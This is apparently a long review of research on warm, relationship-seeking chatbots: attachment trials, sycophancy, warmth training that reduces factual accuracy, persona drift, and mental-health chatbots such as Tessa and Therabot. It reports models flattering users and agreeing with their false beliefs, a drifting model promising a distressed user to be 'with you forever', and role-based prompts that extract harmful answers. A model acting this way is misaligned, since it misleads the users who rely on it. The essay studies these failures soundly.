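A chatbot's manner and its subject can vary independently. A company could let people discuss a break-up with a formal chatbot, or get help with their tax return from a very affectionate one. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested the two separately in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The team came mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. Its main trial involved 2,028 British adults, and the institute has also published their answers about emotional use of AI.

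The researchers needed a way to adjust how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta whose internal workings anyone can alter. As a language model processes text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers. The team trained another list, called a steering vector, that pushes those numbers towards replies that seek a relationship, and added it to them at different strengths:

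*h′* = *h* + *λv*

Here *h* is the model's representation, *v* is the steering vector and *λ* is the strength. At *λ* = 0 the model behaves as usual. At +1 it jokes, describes feelings and experiences as if it had them, and shows a strong interest in the user. At −1 it is cold and formal. Because the change was inside the model, participants could not easily override it through conversation, as they might with a system prompt. In a preliminary test with 297 people, the model seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as *λ* rose, and its replies remained coherent.

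In the main trial, each person talked to a chatbot on one of five settings for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional and personal subjects or British political issues, and varied at random whether the chatbot could draw on their earlier conversations. About 89% of participants completed the trial. The table shows the average effects of the chatbot's manner and the subject discussed, in points on 100-point scales unless otherwise noted.

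| Outcome | Relationship-seeking instead of relationship-avoiding | Emotional instead of political subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Found the chatbot helpful | No significant difference | −4.3 |
| Felt understood by it | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Relied on it | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Felt comfortable disclosing personal information | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Saw it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| Wanted AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |
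| Emotional health after four weeks | No significant difference | −0.06 standard deviations |

A relationship-seeking manner also made people six points sadder when conversations ended. Both a warm manner and emotional subjects therefore encouraged attachment, but neither measurably improved people's lives. A warm chatbot improved mood right after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the month. At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the gap had narrowed to four points, partly because ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions had risen.

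These results support Winer's proposal that chatbots should behave more like computers. A developer could make a chatbot much less like a friend without making it seem less helpful, and users would mind less after a few weeks. The results give less support to a ban on personal subjects. Emotional conversation had its largest effect on reliance, but the researchers counted people as relying on the chatbot if they acted on its advice or wanted to discuss problems with it between sessions. Someone discussing a break-up has more reason to do either than someone debating government policy, so part of the difference probably comes from the subject rather than from unhealthy attachment.

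Emotional health was slightly worse after emotional conversations than after political ones. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 48th. Kirk and colleagues also followed 1,506 people who talked to the chatbot only once. People who discussed politics for a month ended up with somewhat better emotional health than this group, while people who discussed their feelings for a month did not differ from it. This suggests that talking about feelings did no direct harm but took up time that people could have used for something better. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them, so this comparison is weaker evidence.

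Attachment was strongest at a moderate setting of *λ* = 0.5. At *λ* = +1, many people found the chatbot excessive, liked it less and became less attached to it. The researchers then scored 100 leading models on the same scale and found that the typical model of 2025 behaved like their chatbot at about 0.28, fairly close to the setting that produced the most attachment. Kirk and colleagues blame this on training that rewards whatever people like in a single exchange, when a warm manner appeals most. OpenAI's trouble with thumbs-up ratings in April 2025 had a similar cause.

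For each participant, the team also checked whether sadness at the end of conversations rose over the month while enjoyment fell. They call this combination a sign of dependency, though it is not a diagnosis of addiction, and 23% of participants showed it. Some would show it by chance because people's ratings drift up and down, so the comparison between groups is more informative. One more person in every 11 showed the pattern among those who discussed emotional subjects with a relationship-seeking chatbot than among those who discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding one.

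When the trial ended, participants could spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. A moderately plain manner might therefore be kinder than the coldest one, particularly for someone who has confided in a chatbot for weeks.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had found that a more human-like chatbot seemed no more conscious after a single conversation. In Kirk's trial, however, people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot for a month rated AI 11 points higher on seeming conscious than people who used a relationship-avoiding one. They were also about five points more inclined to believe that AI really is conscious, a difference that did not appear among people who had only one conversation. Suleyman's worry about chatbots that claim feelings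 therefore has better support for a month of use than for a few minutes.

Giving the chatbot a memory, by contrast, made little difference to most outcomes. Participants noticed when it remembered them and found it slightly more like a friend, but they often thought a relationship-seeking chatbot was tailored to them even when it had no memory. A rule against storing personal details would protect privacy, but it may do little to prevent attachment, at least in the first month.

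### Flattery and other people

If a chatbot always takes the user's side, friends who don't may come to seem less satisfying. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,075 people across five studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They compared a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which affirmed users' views, with a neutral version that offered several perspectives. Both used the same tone and discussed the same kinds of personal problem.

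In one study, 592 people described a problem, discussed it with one of the two versions, and then imagined discussing it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had talked to the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to make that person understand them (*d* = 0.18). They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough (*d* = 0.26). Both effects are small, and the researchers measured what people expected, not how later conversations went.

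The longest study ran for three weeks and had 1,364 participants. People assigned to a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about subjects such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. By the end, users of the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Both groups spent as much time with other people and felt as well understood by them. But users of the sycophantic version felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by other people, and this narrower gap statistically explained a good part of their lower satisfaction. They were also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family.

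An effect of a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale would be hard to notice in one person's life. The researchers also chose topics where the user was considering something unwise, and flattery is most likely to matter there. Still, the effects were no stronger among people with weak social ties, so if they persist, they could slightly affect many ordinary users. Three weeks is too short to tell whether the effects would grow or fade.

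Ibrahim and colleagues' results are a better argument for changing how chatbots give personal advice than for stopping them from giving it. The lower satisfaction appeared in comparison with users of the neutral version, who also confided in a chatbot. If the student asks whether she should send her ex-boyfriend an angry message, a chatbot could discuss it kindly and still describe how he might take it. But users may not choose such a chatbot. In another study, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging version without knowing which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was more useful. Personality settings like those in ChatGPT may therefore lead people to choose flattering chatbots.

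### Coaches and romantic partners on Reddit

Researchers can assign a topic or tone in a trial, but they can hardly assign someone a two-year romantic relationship with a chatbot, so they have to rely on observation to study roles that people develop by themselves. Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Frictionless Love*, collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities about AI companions and used a language model to find 8,207 descriptions of a user and a chatbot interacting. They sorted these into ten roles. "Friend" accounted for 36%, "romantic partner" for 31% and "coach" for 13%. The rest included therapists, guardians and philosophers.

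The researchers had the model look for signs of behavioural addiction in each description. Romantic partners were often associated with using the chatbot to change one's mood (38%) and with strong attachment (15%). Disruption to daily life, such as damage to work or relationships, was more common with coaches (25%) and guardians (19%), roles that users often valued for practical help. This gives some reason to doubt that replacing romance with self-improvement makes a chatbot safe. Agarwal and colleagues still name romantic companions as their example of a role that might need stricter rules.

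However, the percentages are rough. They measure shares of interactions in posts, not of people, and more than 60% of the posts came from a single Replika forum. The model also labeled harm broadly. One user wrote that she was "blushing and squirming" and distracted at work after sending her companion a picture of a burrito. The model labeled this as a harm and two signs of addiction, though another reader might see it as a crush. Human annotators checked only small samples, and the model's labels for addiction signs matched theirs 80% of the time.

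Even with perfect labels, the study could not show that coaching causes more disruption than romance. People may ask a chatbot for coaching because their lives are already in disorder, and people who are happy with a romantic chatbot may not mention disruptions such as missed dinners. The study is most useful for suggesting a trial that nobody seems to have run, which would randomly assign people to a chatbot coach or a chatbot friend.

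### Comparison groups, users and time

Whether a personal chatbot looks helpful or harmful depends a good deal on what it is compared with. In these trials, it relieved loneliness better than doing nothing for 15 minutes, about as well as writing a daily sentence in a journal over two weeks, and less well than contact with another student. The relevant comparison for a restriction is what users would do instead. A student who can't confide in ChatGPT at midnight might text a friend, but she might also find a less careful chatbot or lie awake. These trials don't show how often each would happen, because none took a personal chatbot away from people who already wanted one.

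The trials also provide little evidence about the rare, severe cases that led to the lawsuits. If OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% is right, a trial with 2,028 participants would include about three people who were too attached to a chatbot, too few to noticeably change an average. The large trials recruited adults, so they can't show how chatbots affect a 14-year-old. Clinical trials of therapy chatbots recruit people with more serious problems, but those chatbots have a narrower purpose than companions.

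An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a review of research by an international group of experts, was similarly cautious. It said AI companions might reduce loneliness and depression, but listed emotional dependence and reported cases of self-harm among the concerns. It called the potential risks "underexplored" and expected them to vary by user group, use and software design. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the loneliness experiments by De Freitas and colleagues and the trial by Fang and colleagues. The trials by Kirk and by Ibrahim and their colleagues have since provided some detail about the effects of design and support the expectation that it matters, but they provide much less evidence about which users are most at risk.

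None of the trials lasted longer than about a month, but some people keep a companion for years. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI and followed up about a year later. It reports that sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. A four-week trial could miss such a harm, but users had chosen how much to rely on the chatbot. Only 439 of them answered the second survey, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. The researchers applied a statistical correction for the missing people, but it depends on assumptions about why they left, and some may have been busy with new friends while others were too unhappy to answer.

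## Experiments on whether a friendly model stays accurate

A warm manner may change what a chatbot tells people as well as how they feel about it. People often soften bad news, tell white lies or let a mistake pass to protect a friendship, and language models learn from text that such people wrote. If kind words and a reluctance to contradict go together in that text, training a model to use kind words may also teach it not to contradict people. The student with the essay and the break-up would then have a chatbot that comforts her well but doesn't correct a wrong date in her second paragraph.

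### Five models trained to be warmer

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, tested whether friendlier models stay accurate. The researchers took 1,617 publicly shared ChatGPT conversations and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each of the 3,667 replies with more empathy, validation and informal language, while keeping the meaning and facts the same. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and two sizes of Meta's Llama on the warmer conversations.

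The researchers compared each warm model with its original on questions with known answers about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, most models call the idea a hoax, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response", according to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026).

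The team also added sentences to the questions. Some expressed an emotion, some described the user's relationship with the chatbot, and some stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The average increases in error can be converted to extra wrong answers per 1,000 questions, so an increase of 7.43 percentage points is about 74 extra wrong answers.

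| What the user wrote | Increase in errors (percentage points) | Extra wrong answers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 | 74 |
| The question and an emotion | 8.87 | 89 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 | 119 |
| The question and a false belief | 11 | 110 |
| The question, an emotion and a false belief | 12.1 | 121 |

If an original model got 150 of 1,000 plain questions wrong, its warm version would get about 224 wrong. The gap grew by only about 15 errors when users expressed emotion, so most of the loss of accuracy appeared even when they expressed none. Sadness accounted for the increase, while anger and happiness made no significant difference.

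The study's abstract gives a larger range, 10 to 30 percentage points, and Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) write in the university's announcement that warmth makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate". Those figures describe the worse cases, so the average for plain questions is a better guide to what a typical user would notice.

### Warmth or the extra training

Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues looked for explanations other than warmth. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models' replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only slightly, to 6.99 points.

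In the most important check, the team trained three of the five models on the same conversations, but with the replies rewritten to be cold (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so this amount of training did not by itself make models inaccurate. Asking for warmth in the system prompt also increased errors, but less, and less consistently, than fine-tuning for warmth did.

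A cold rewrite isn't a neutral comparison, however. It may improve accuracy by removing padding and hedging, which would hide any damage from the training itself. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added the missing comparison by training models on the original replies, with no change of tone. They rebuilt the dataset at nearly ten times the size and used three small models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Averaging their results across the three models gives these scores on tests that both teams used:

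| Test | Before training | Trained on the original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| Medicine (MedQA) | 64% | 59% | 59% |

On these tests, the warm models and the models trained on ordinary replies lost about the same amount of accuracy. Shi and colleagues blame the mismatch between long, meandering conversations and short factual questions. Copying replies from an older version of ChatGPT may also have hurt newer models.

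The two studies can both be right. Ibrahim's team did not train a version with an ordinary tone, and Shi's did not train a cold one, so extra training may reduce accuracy somewhat and a terse style may restore it. If so, the training itself caused some of the 74 extra errors, and warmth caused fewer than the Oxford figures suggest. But Shi's models had only about eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and extra training may damage models that small more easily.

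The finding about false beliefs has held up better. Shi's team did not repeat that test, and their own measure of sycophancy could not rise much, because all three models already sided with the user more than 93% of the time before any training. Their results also contain some evidence against uniform warmth. One test has a model show what it believes, then pressures it to contradict that belief. In all six comparisons, models trained to vary their tone by subject stayed honest more often than models trained to be warm about everything.

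Research on models' internal activity also gives the hypothesis some support. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity that correspond to emotions. *The geometry of yes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarises their finding that strengthening the patterns for "loving", "happy" and "calm" was linked to more sycophancy, while suppressing them made the model less sycophantic but harsher. One would expect this if a model had learned kindness and agreement together.

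A model probably learns much of its sycophancy early in training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models. After learning from example conversations, the models were on average about as sycophantic as the finished versions. Later training on people's judgments of which answer is better increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. OpenAI's trouble with thumbs-up ratings in April 2025 shows that user feedback can make flattery worse, but a company that ignored such ratings would still have a sycophantic model to correct.

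*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) tested 13 small models playing 275 characters in response to users who wanted agreement. In nine of the models, more agreeable characters agreed more often. Yet most models agreed less when playing a character than when not playing one. One version of Llama agreed 36% of the time as an ordinary assistant and only 5% on average in character. The researchers counted agreement with keyword searches, which can miss a tactful objection, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, giving a chatbot a persona doesn't seem to make it flatter users unless the persona is very accommodating.

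### Asking current models for both

The models in the Oxford study date from 2024, and newer ones might combine warmth and accuracy better. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from 2026. Another model played a user who pushed for a particular answer over five messages, for instance by describing anxiety about a performance review while seeking approval for manipulating test data. A third model judged each conversation for sycophancy and, separately, for coldness, such as ignoring or distorting what the user had shared. Judging the two separately matters because a test that counts any sympathy as sycophancy would give a chatbot a better score for being unkind.

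Under ordinary instructions, the eight models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the 390 conversations designed to provoke sycophancy. Seven of them were cold in at most 5.5% of the 110 conversations that tested for coldness. The researchers then told the models to put accuracy first. For four models, they also wrote a prompt telling the model to be firm about facts and proportionately warm. The table shows the results for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

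| Instructions | Gemini: sycophantic | Gemini: cold | Astra: sycophantic | Astra: cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

Asking Astra for warmth as well as accuracy, rather than accuracy alone, led to about five more sycophantic conversations per 100 and about 15 fewer cold ones. That trade-off seems worthwhile for most personal conversations, though perhaps not for questions about medication. Sycophancy increased more with Gemini, so the size of the trade-off depends a great deal on the model.

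The rates are higher than ordinary users would see, because the team favoured scenarios that another model had already handled badly. The researchers also tuned the combined prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. Even so, the result shows that a model can become less sycophantic without becoming colder, so warmth and accuracy are not simply opposites.

In 94% of the cases of sycophancy that the judge cited, the problem appeared after the first reply. Tests that use single questions, like the Oxford study, would miss most of these lapses. Both kinds of failure were most common in conversations about family and friends and least common in those about science and technology. This gives some support to limiting chatbots to tasks.

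The benefit of longer reasoning is less clear. Many current models can work through a problem before they reply, which might help them detect a false claim before agreeing with it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tested 14 models for sycophancy caused by information about the user, but with reasoning switched off, so its results don't show whether reasoning would help.

### Persona drift

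A chatbot can also start out frank and careful and become less so during a conversation. Persona drift, in which a model moves away from the character its developer trained, may help explain Bing's declaration of love to Roose. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure this drift inside three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters.

Like the steering vector in Kirk's trial, their method treats the model's internal activity as long lists of numbers. The researchers told each model to play 275 characters, including a consultant, a lawyer, a bard and a ghost. Each character answered 240 questions under five different prompts, for a total of 1,200 answers. The researchers averaged the internal numbers over the answers that fitted each role, and did the same for answers the model gave as its usual self. They then subtracted the average of all the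 characters from the usual assistant's average and named the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. Roles such as evaluator and consultant are at one end, and ghosts, bards and hermits are at the other.

The team then had other AI systems play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the assistant end when the subject was coding or writing. They moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions of whether AI is conscious. A model's position depended mainly on the user's latest message. It moved away when users confessed distress or demanded that it describe its inner life, and stayed near the assistant end when they asked for a checklist or a technical explanation.

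So even under a limit on conversation length like Bing's, one very personal message could make the model drift from the assistant persona. Distance from that persona is a risk but not a harm in itself. Models playing an angel and a demon were about equally far from it, but the demon gave harmful answers more often.

Lu's team could also hold a model in place. They set a minimum position on the axis and corrected the model's internal numbers whenever they fell below it:

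*h′* = *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Here *h* is the list of internal numbers, *v* is the Assistant Axis and *τ* is the minimum. The model's position on the axis is ⟨*h*, *v*⟩, found by multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the results. Suppose each list had only two entries, with *h* = (5, 0), *v* = (0.6, 0.8) and *τ* = 5. The position is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3, which is 2 below the minimum. The formula therefore adds 2*v* to *h*, giving (6.2, 1.6), whose position is exactly 5. If the position had been 7, which is above the minimum, the formula would have left *h* unchanged.

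The researchers tried this on two of the models with 1,100 prompts that used a role to try to extract harmful answers. It cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The prompts had originally succeeded well over half the time, so many still worked. The researchers also chose the settings that did best on these same tests, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is.

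The evidence about distressed users is thinner because it comes from a few simulated conversations. In one, a user who had confided a trauma planned to stop speaking to anyone else, and Qwen replied, "I will be with you forever". When the researchers replayed the user's messages with the correction in place, the model's reply was still supportive but suggested contact with other people. Only a trial with real users could show how often the correction would have this effect.

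Chatbots that only do tasks can drift too. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied recordings of long programming sessions, some with thousands of steps. They paused the work at various points and asked unrelated questions, such as which programming language the model liked best. A model that normally said it had no preferences might now answer "Python". Of 23 models tested on one long session, 17 had moved clearly away from their usual manner. This is compatible with Lu's finding about coding, since these sessions were far longer and the team measured tone rather than internal position. Naming a favourite language is also much less worrying than encouraging someone to cut off their friends. One short reminder restored the usual manner in nearly all the models it was tried on, although results from comparison messages suggest that almost any interruption might have the same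 effect.

### One persona, switched modes or separate products

A company that wants to serve both purposes could give its chatbot one persona for everything. The results from GPT-6 Astra favour this design, because a single prompt made the model firmer about facts and kept it kind. Lu's results also favour it. The researchers took two pretrained models that had not yet been trained to act as assistants and pushed them towards the assistant end of the axis. The models then wrote more often about therapists and consultants, and about people who were friendly and kind. A chatbot can apparently stay close to the assistant persona and still comfort someone. Romance may be harder to include, since "romantic" was one of the roles furthest from the assistant in Gemma, one of the three models.

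The student would benefit from a single persona because she may ask for help with her essay and mention in the same message that she has been crying all day. The danger is that a developer makes the persona warmer, checks it on the usual knowledge and mathematics tests, and sees nothing wrong, as would have happened with most of the Oxford models. Tests for such a chatbot need to include users who are sad, mistaken and persistent.

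A single product can switch modes to suit its tone to each task. Shi and colleagues trained three models to do this with 4,803 examples, using a direct tone for mathematics and law, a firm one for users seeking agreement, a professional one for medicine and a warm one for emotional support. Qwen's score for honesty under pressure rose from 31% to 51%, while uniform warmth on the same questions lowered it to 22%. The other two models became slightly less honest, but uniform warmth reduced their honesty more. The Llama model also sided with users a little less often, though it still did so about 90% of the time.

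The team chose the tone based on the source of each question, but a real product has to choose it based on the message itself, and a wrong choice can do harm. When the researchers added emotional remarks to medical questions, the original Llama model's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes offered crisis resources instead of answering. Someone frightened about a drug interaction still needs information about the drugs. An accuracy mode that came on at the wrong moment would make the opposite mistake of dismissing what people had said, as Gemini did when it put accuracy first.

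A model may also stop following a mode set by a prompt as the conversation goes on. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites research in which models noticeably drifted from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. Repeating the instructions might help, as the reminder did in the programming sessions. Sending the message to a different model, as ChatGPT's routing does, avoids relying on the prompt, but users who are attached to the first model may resent the change.

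Keeping a task assistant accurate is easier if it is a separate product from a social chatbot. The cold models in the Oxford study were about as accurate as the originals or better, so a company could sell a terse assistant without making it less reliable. The company would still have to deal with the sycophancy that models pick up early in training and with drift in very long sessions.

The companion is the harder product to build because people would still ask it factual questions, often when they were upset. A woman who has been telling her companion about her divorce may want to know whether she can take a painkiller with her antidepressants, and she is unlikely to open another app to find out. She would be asking the warmest model while sad, and Ibrahim's team found 119 extra errors per 1,000 questions in that situation. Separating the two products would protect people who only want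 a task done, but it would leave the companion's users with less reliable answers unless the company also trained the companion to be truthful, and a company that knew how to do that would have much less need for two products.

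## Mental-health chatbots built for one purpose

A chatbot with a narrow purpose can still deal with very personal subjects. Many mental-health chatbots do little except guide people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a treatment in which people learn to notice and question thoughts that make them feel worse. If such chatbots can help people in distress without becoming their friends, companies and legislatures have an option besides search tools and companions.

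### Tessa and Woebot

Researchers designed the chatbot Tessa to help prevent eating disorders, with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American non-profit. It could only choose among prewritten replies, because its designers thought AI was not ready for people with eating disorders. One designer, the psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, says in Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) that by design "it couldn't go off the rails".

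In 2022 Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added a feature that wrote new answers with generative AI. The following spring, NEDA decided to close its helpline, which had operated for more than 20 years, and began promoting Tessa. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, tried the chatbot, and it gave her weight-loss tips, including a weekly target and a daily calorie limit. NEDA took Tessa offline on 30 May 2023, less than 24 hours after she sent it screenshots. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) describes Tessa as a planned replacement for the helpline's staff, but NEDA later said that closing the helpline and promoting Tessa were separate decisions.

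NEDA said Cass had changed Tessa without its knowledge, while Cass said their contract covered the change. Prewritten text may have been a problem as well as generated text. In October 2022 NEDA had passed on a complaint that Tessa was telling people to replace "unhealthy" snacks with fruit. Cass said this advice came from prewritten text, and Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team had not written it. To keep a scripted chatbot safe, experts need to control later changes to the script as well as the original text.

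Tessa's dieting advice was on topic, and a filter that allowed only food, weight and body image would have let it through. The same advice might be harmless to most people but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder, so a topic limit could not replace experts who chose each reply.

Woebot, a friendly character that led people through cognitive behavioral therapy exercises, launched on Facebook Messenger in 2017. In its first trial, college students who used it for two weeks became less depressed than students who only received information. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reports a moderate difference in depression, about 0.44 standard deviations, and no significant difference in anxiety.

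Woebot's scripted replies were safe but often misunderstood users' problems. Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience*, randomly assigned 160 adults to the scripted version or a generative one that used a language model. When the chatbot summed up a user's problem, users agreed with the generative version 98% of the time and with the scripted one 69% of the time. Yet after two weeks, the two groups were about equally satisfied and felt an equally strong bond with Woebot. People apparently tolerate a chatbot that misunderstands them fairly often, at least over two weeks. The researchers worked for Woebot's maker, and they excluded anyone who had recently attempted suicide or had a plan to.

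Woebot Health closed its app on 30 June 2025. Aguilar's *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (2025) reports that the company's founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the requirements of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. STAT's *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down* (2025) reports that she also argued AI was moving faster than the FDA could regulate it. In 2021, the FDA had singled out the company's product for postpartum depression as a possible breakthrough, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025).

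General-purpose chatbots did not face the same obstacle, because their makers don't market them as treatments. When the FDA's advisers met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health, the chair said the meeting would not focus on broadly available tools. An American with depression could therefore talk to ChatGPT even though the FDA had not reviewed it, while a company that wanted to offer a narrower treatment had to prove that it worked.

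### Therabot and its human supervisors

Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College began developing in 2019, generates its own replies. The team first tried training models on peer-support forums and psychotherapy transcripts, but the results were unsafe or ineffective, according to the FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a summary of the advisers' meeting. They then had experts write example conversations based on CBT and trained Therabot on those.

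Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes the first clinical trial of a generative therapy chatbot, Therabot. The researchers randomly assigned 106 people to use Therabot and 104 to a control group without access. Participants had depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Therabot users had unlimited access and regular prompts for four weeks. For the next four weeks, they could still start conversations but received no prompts.

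After eight weeks, symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety. Concerns about weight and body image had fallen by 19% in the eating-disorder group. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* points out that this group did not have an established eating disorder, so the result is more relevant to prevention than treatment.

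These percentages compare users with their own earlier scores, and people often improve without treatment. Suppose depression scores fell from 16 to 8 among Therabot users and from 16 to 13 in the control group. Users' symptoms would have halved, but Therabot would account for only five of the eight points. The control group was also waiting for access, and almost any attention may be better than waiting. The FDA's advisers wanted future trials to use stronger comparisons. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) used a more useful comparison, assigning 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessment alone. But with about 60 people in each group, such a trial can reliably detect only fairly large differences.

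Therabot's team told the FDA's advisers that they had monitored every message in near real time. Software looked for signs of a crisis, and staff reviewed the conversations and stepped in when necessary. If Therabot detected suicidal thoughts, it displayed a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line. The trial therefore tested a chatbot with human supervision, and a company that released it without the staff could not count on the same safety. Michael Heinz, the study's first author, said that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously" in mental health.

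People became attached to Therabot despite its narrow purpose. They used it for an average of six hours, often started conversations themselves, and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients rate their bond with a human therapist. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior author, had not expected people to treat the software almost like a friend. He later told the FDA's advisers that a bond is normal in treatment and that a good design should direct it towards getting better. On this view, the important difference between Therabot and Replika is how each chatbot uses people's trust. That difference is harder to write into a law than a ban on friendship, because a regulator would have to examine conversations to see it.

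### How long the benefits last

JCOTS reports that chatbots trained to treat mental health conditions reduced depression and anxiety after two months, but that the benefit was negligible by three months. The finding comes from a 2024 meta-analysis by Zhong, Luo and Zhang, which combined 18 trials with a total of 3,477 participants. According to the summary in *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, only two of the trials followed people for three months, so the evidence that the benefit disappears is weak.

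Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026) combined 29 trials in *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*. They found a benefit for depression of 0.55 standard deviations at the end of treatment and 0.32 at follow-up. For anxiety, the benefit was 0.26 at the end of treatment and no longer statistically significant at follow-up. They rated the certainty of this evidence as low or very low. Another meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*, found a benefit of 0.40 for depression and practically none for anxiety.

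Most of this evidence concerns older programs. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* concludes that scripted chatbots modestly reduce depression but that too few trials have tested those based on language models. The Therabot trial measured symptoms for only eight weeks, so it can't show whether its larger improvements lasted.

If people feel better only while they keep using a chatbot, its maker has both a medical and a commercial reason to keep them talking. A treatment that someone needs every evening for years would be hard to tell apart from a companion.

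### Answers in an emergency

General-purpose chatbots have responded much better than companion chatbots to simulated teenagers in crisis. In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025), one researcher played teenagers with suicidal thoughts, a history of sexual assault or a drug problem. He raised each problem with 10 general-purpose chatbots and 15 companion chatbots, and two paediatricians rated the conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

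| Rating of the conversation | General-purpose chatbots | Companion chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | 83.3% | 22.2% |
| Empathetic | 93.3% | 42.2% |
| Recognised the need for further care | 90.0% | 40.0% |
| Referred the teenager to specific help | 73.3% | 11.1% |

The companions did worse even on empathy, supposedly their main purpose. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 75 conversations, but the gap is too large to be chance. The researchers left out chatbots made for mental health, so their results don't show whether those do better.

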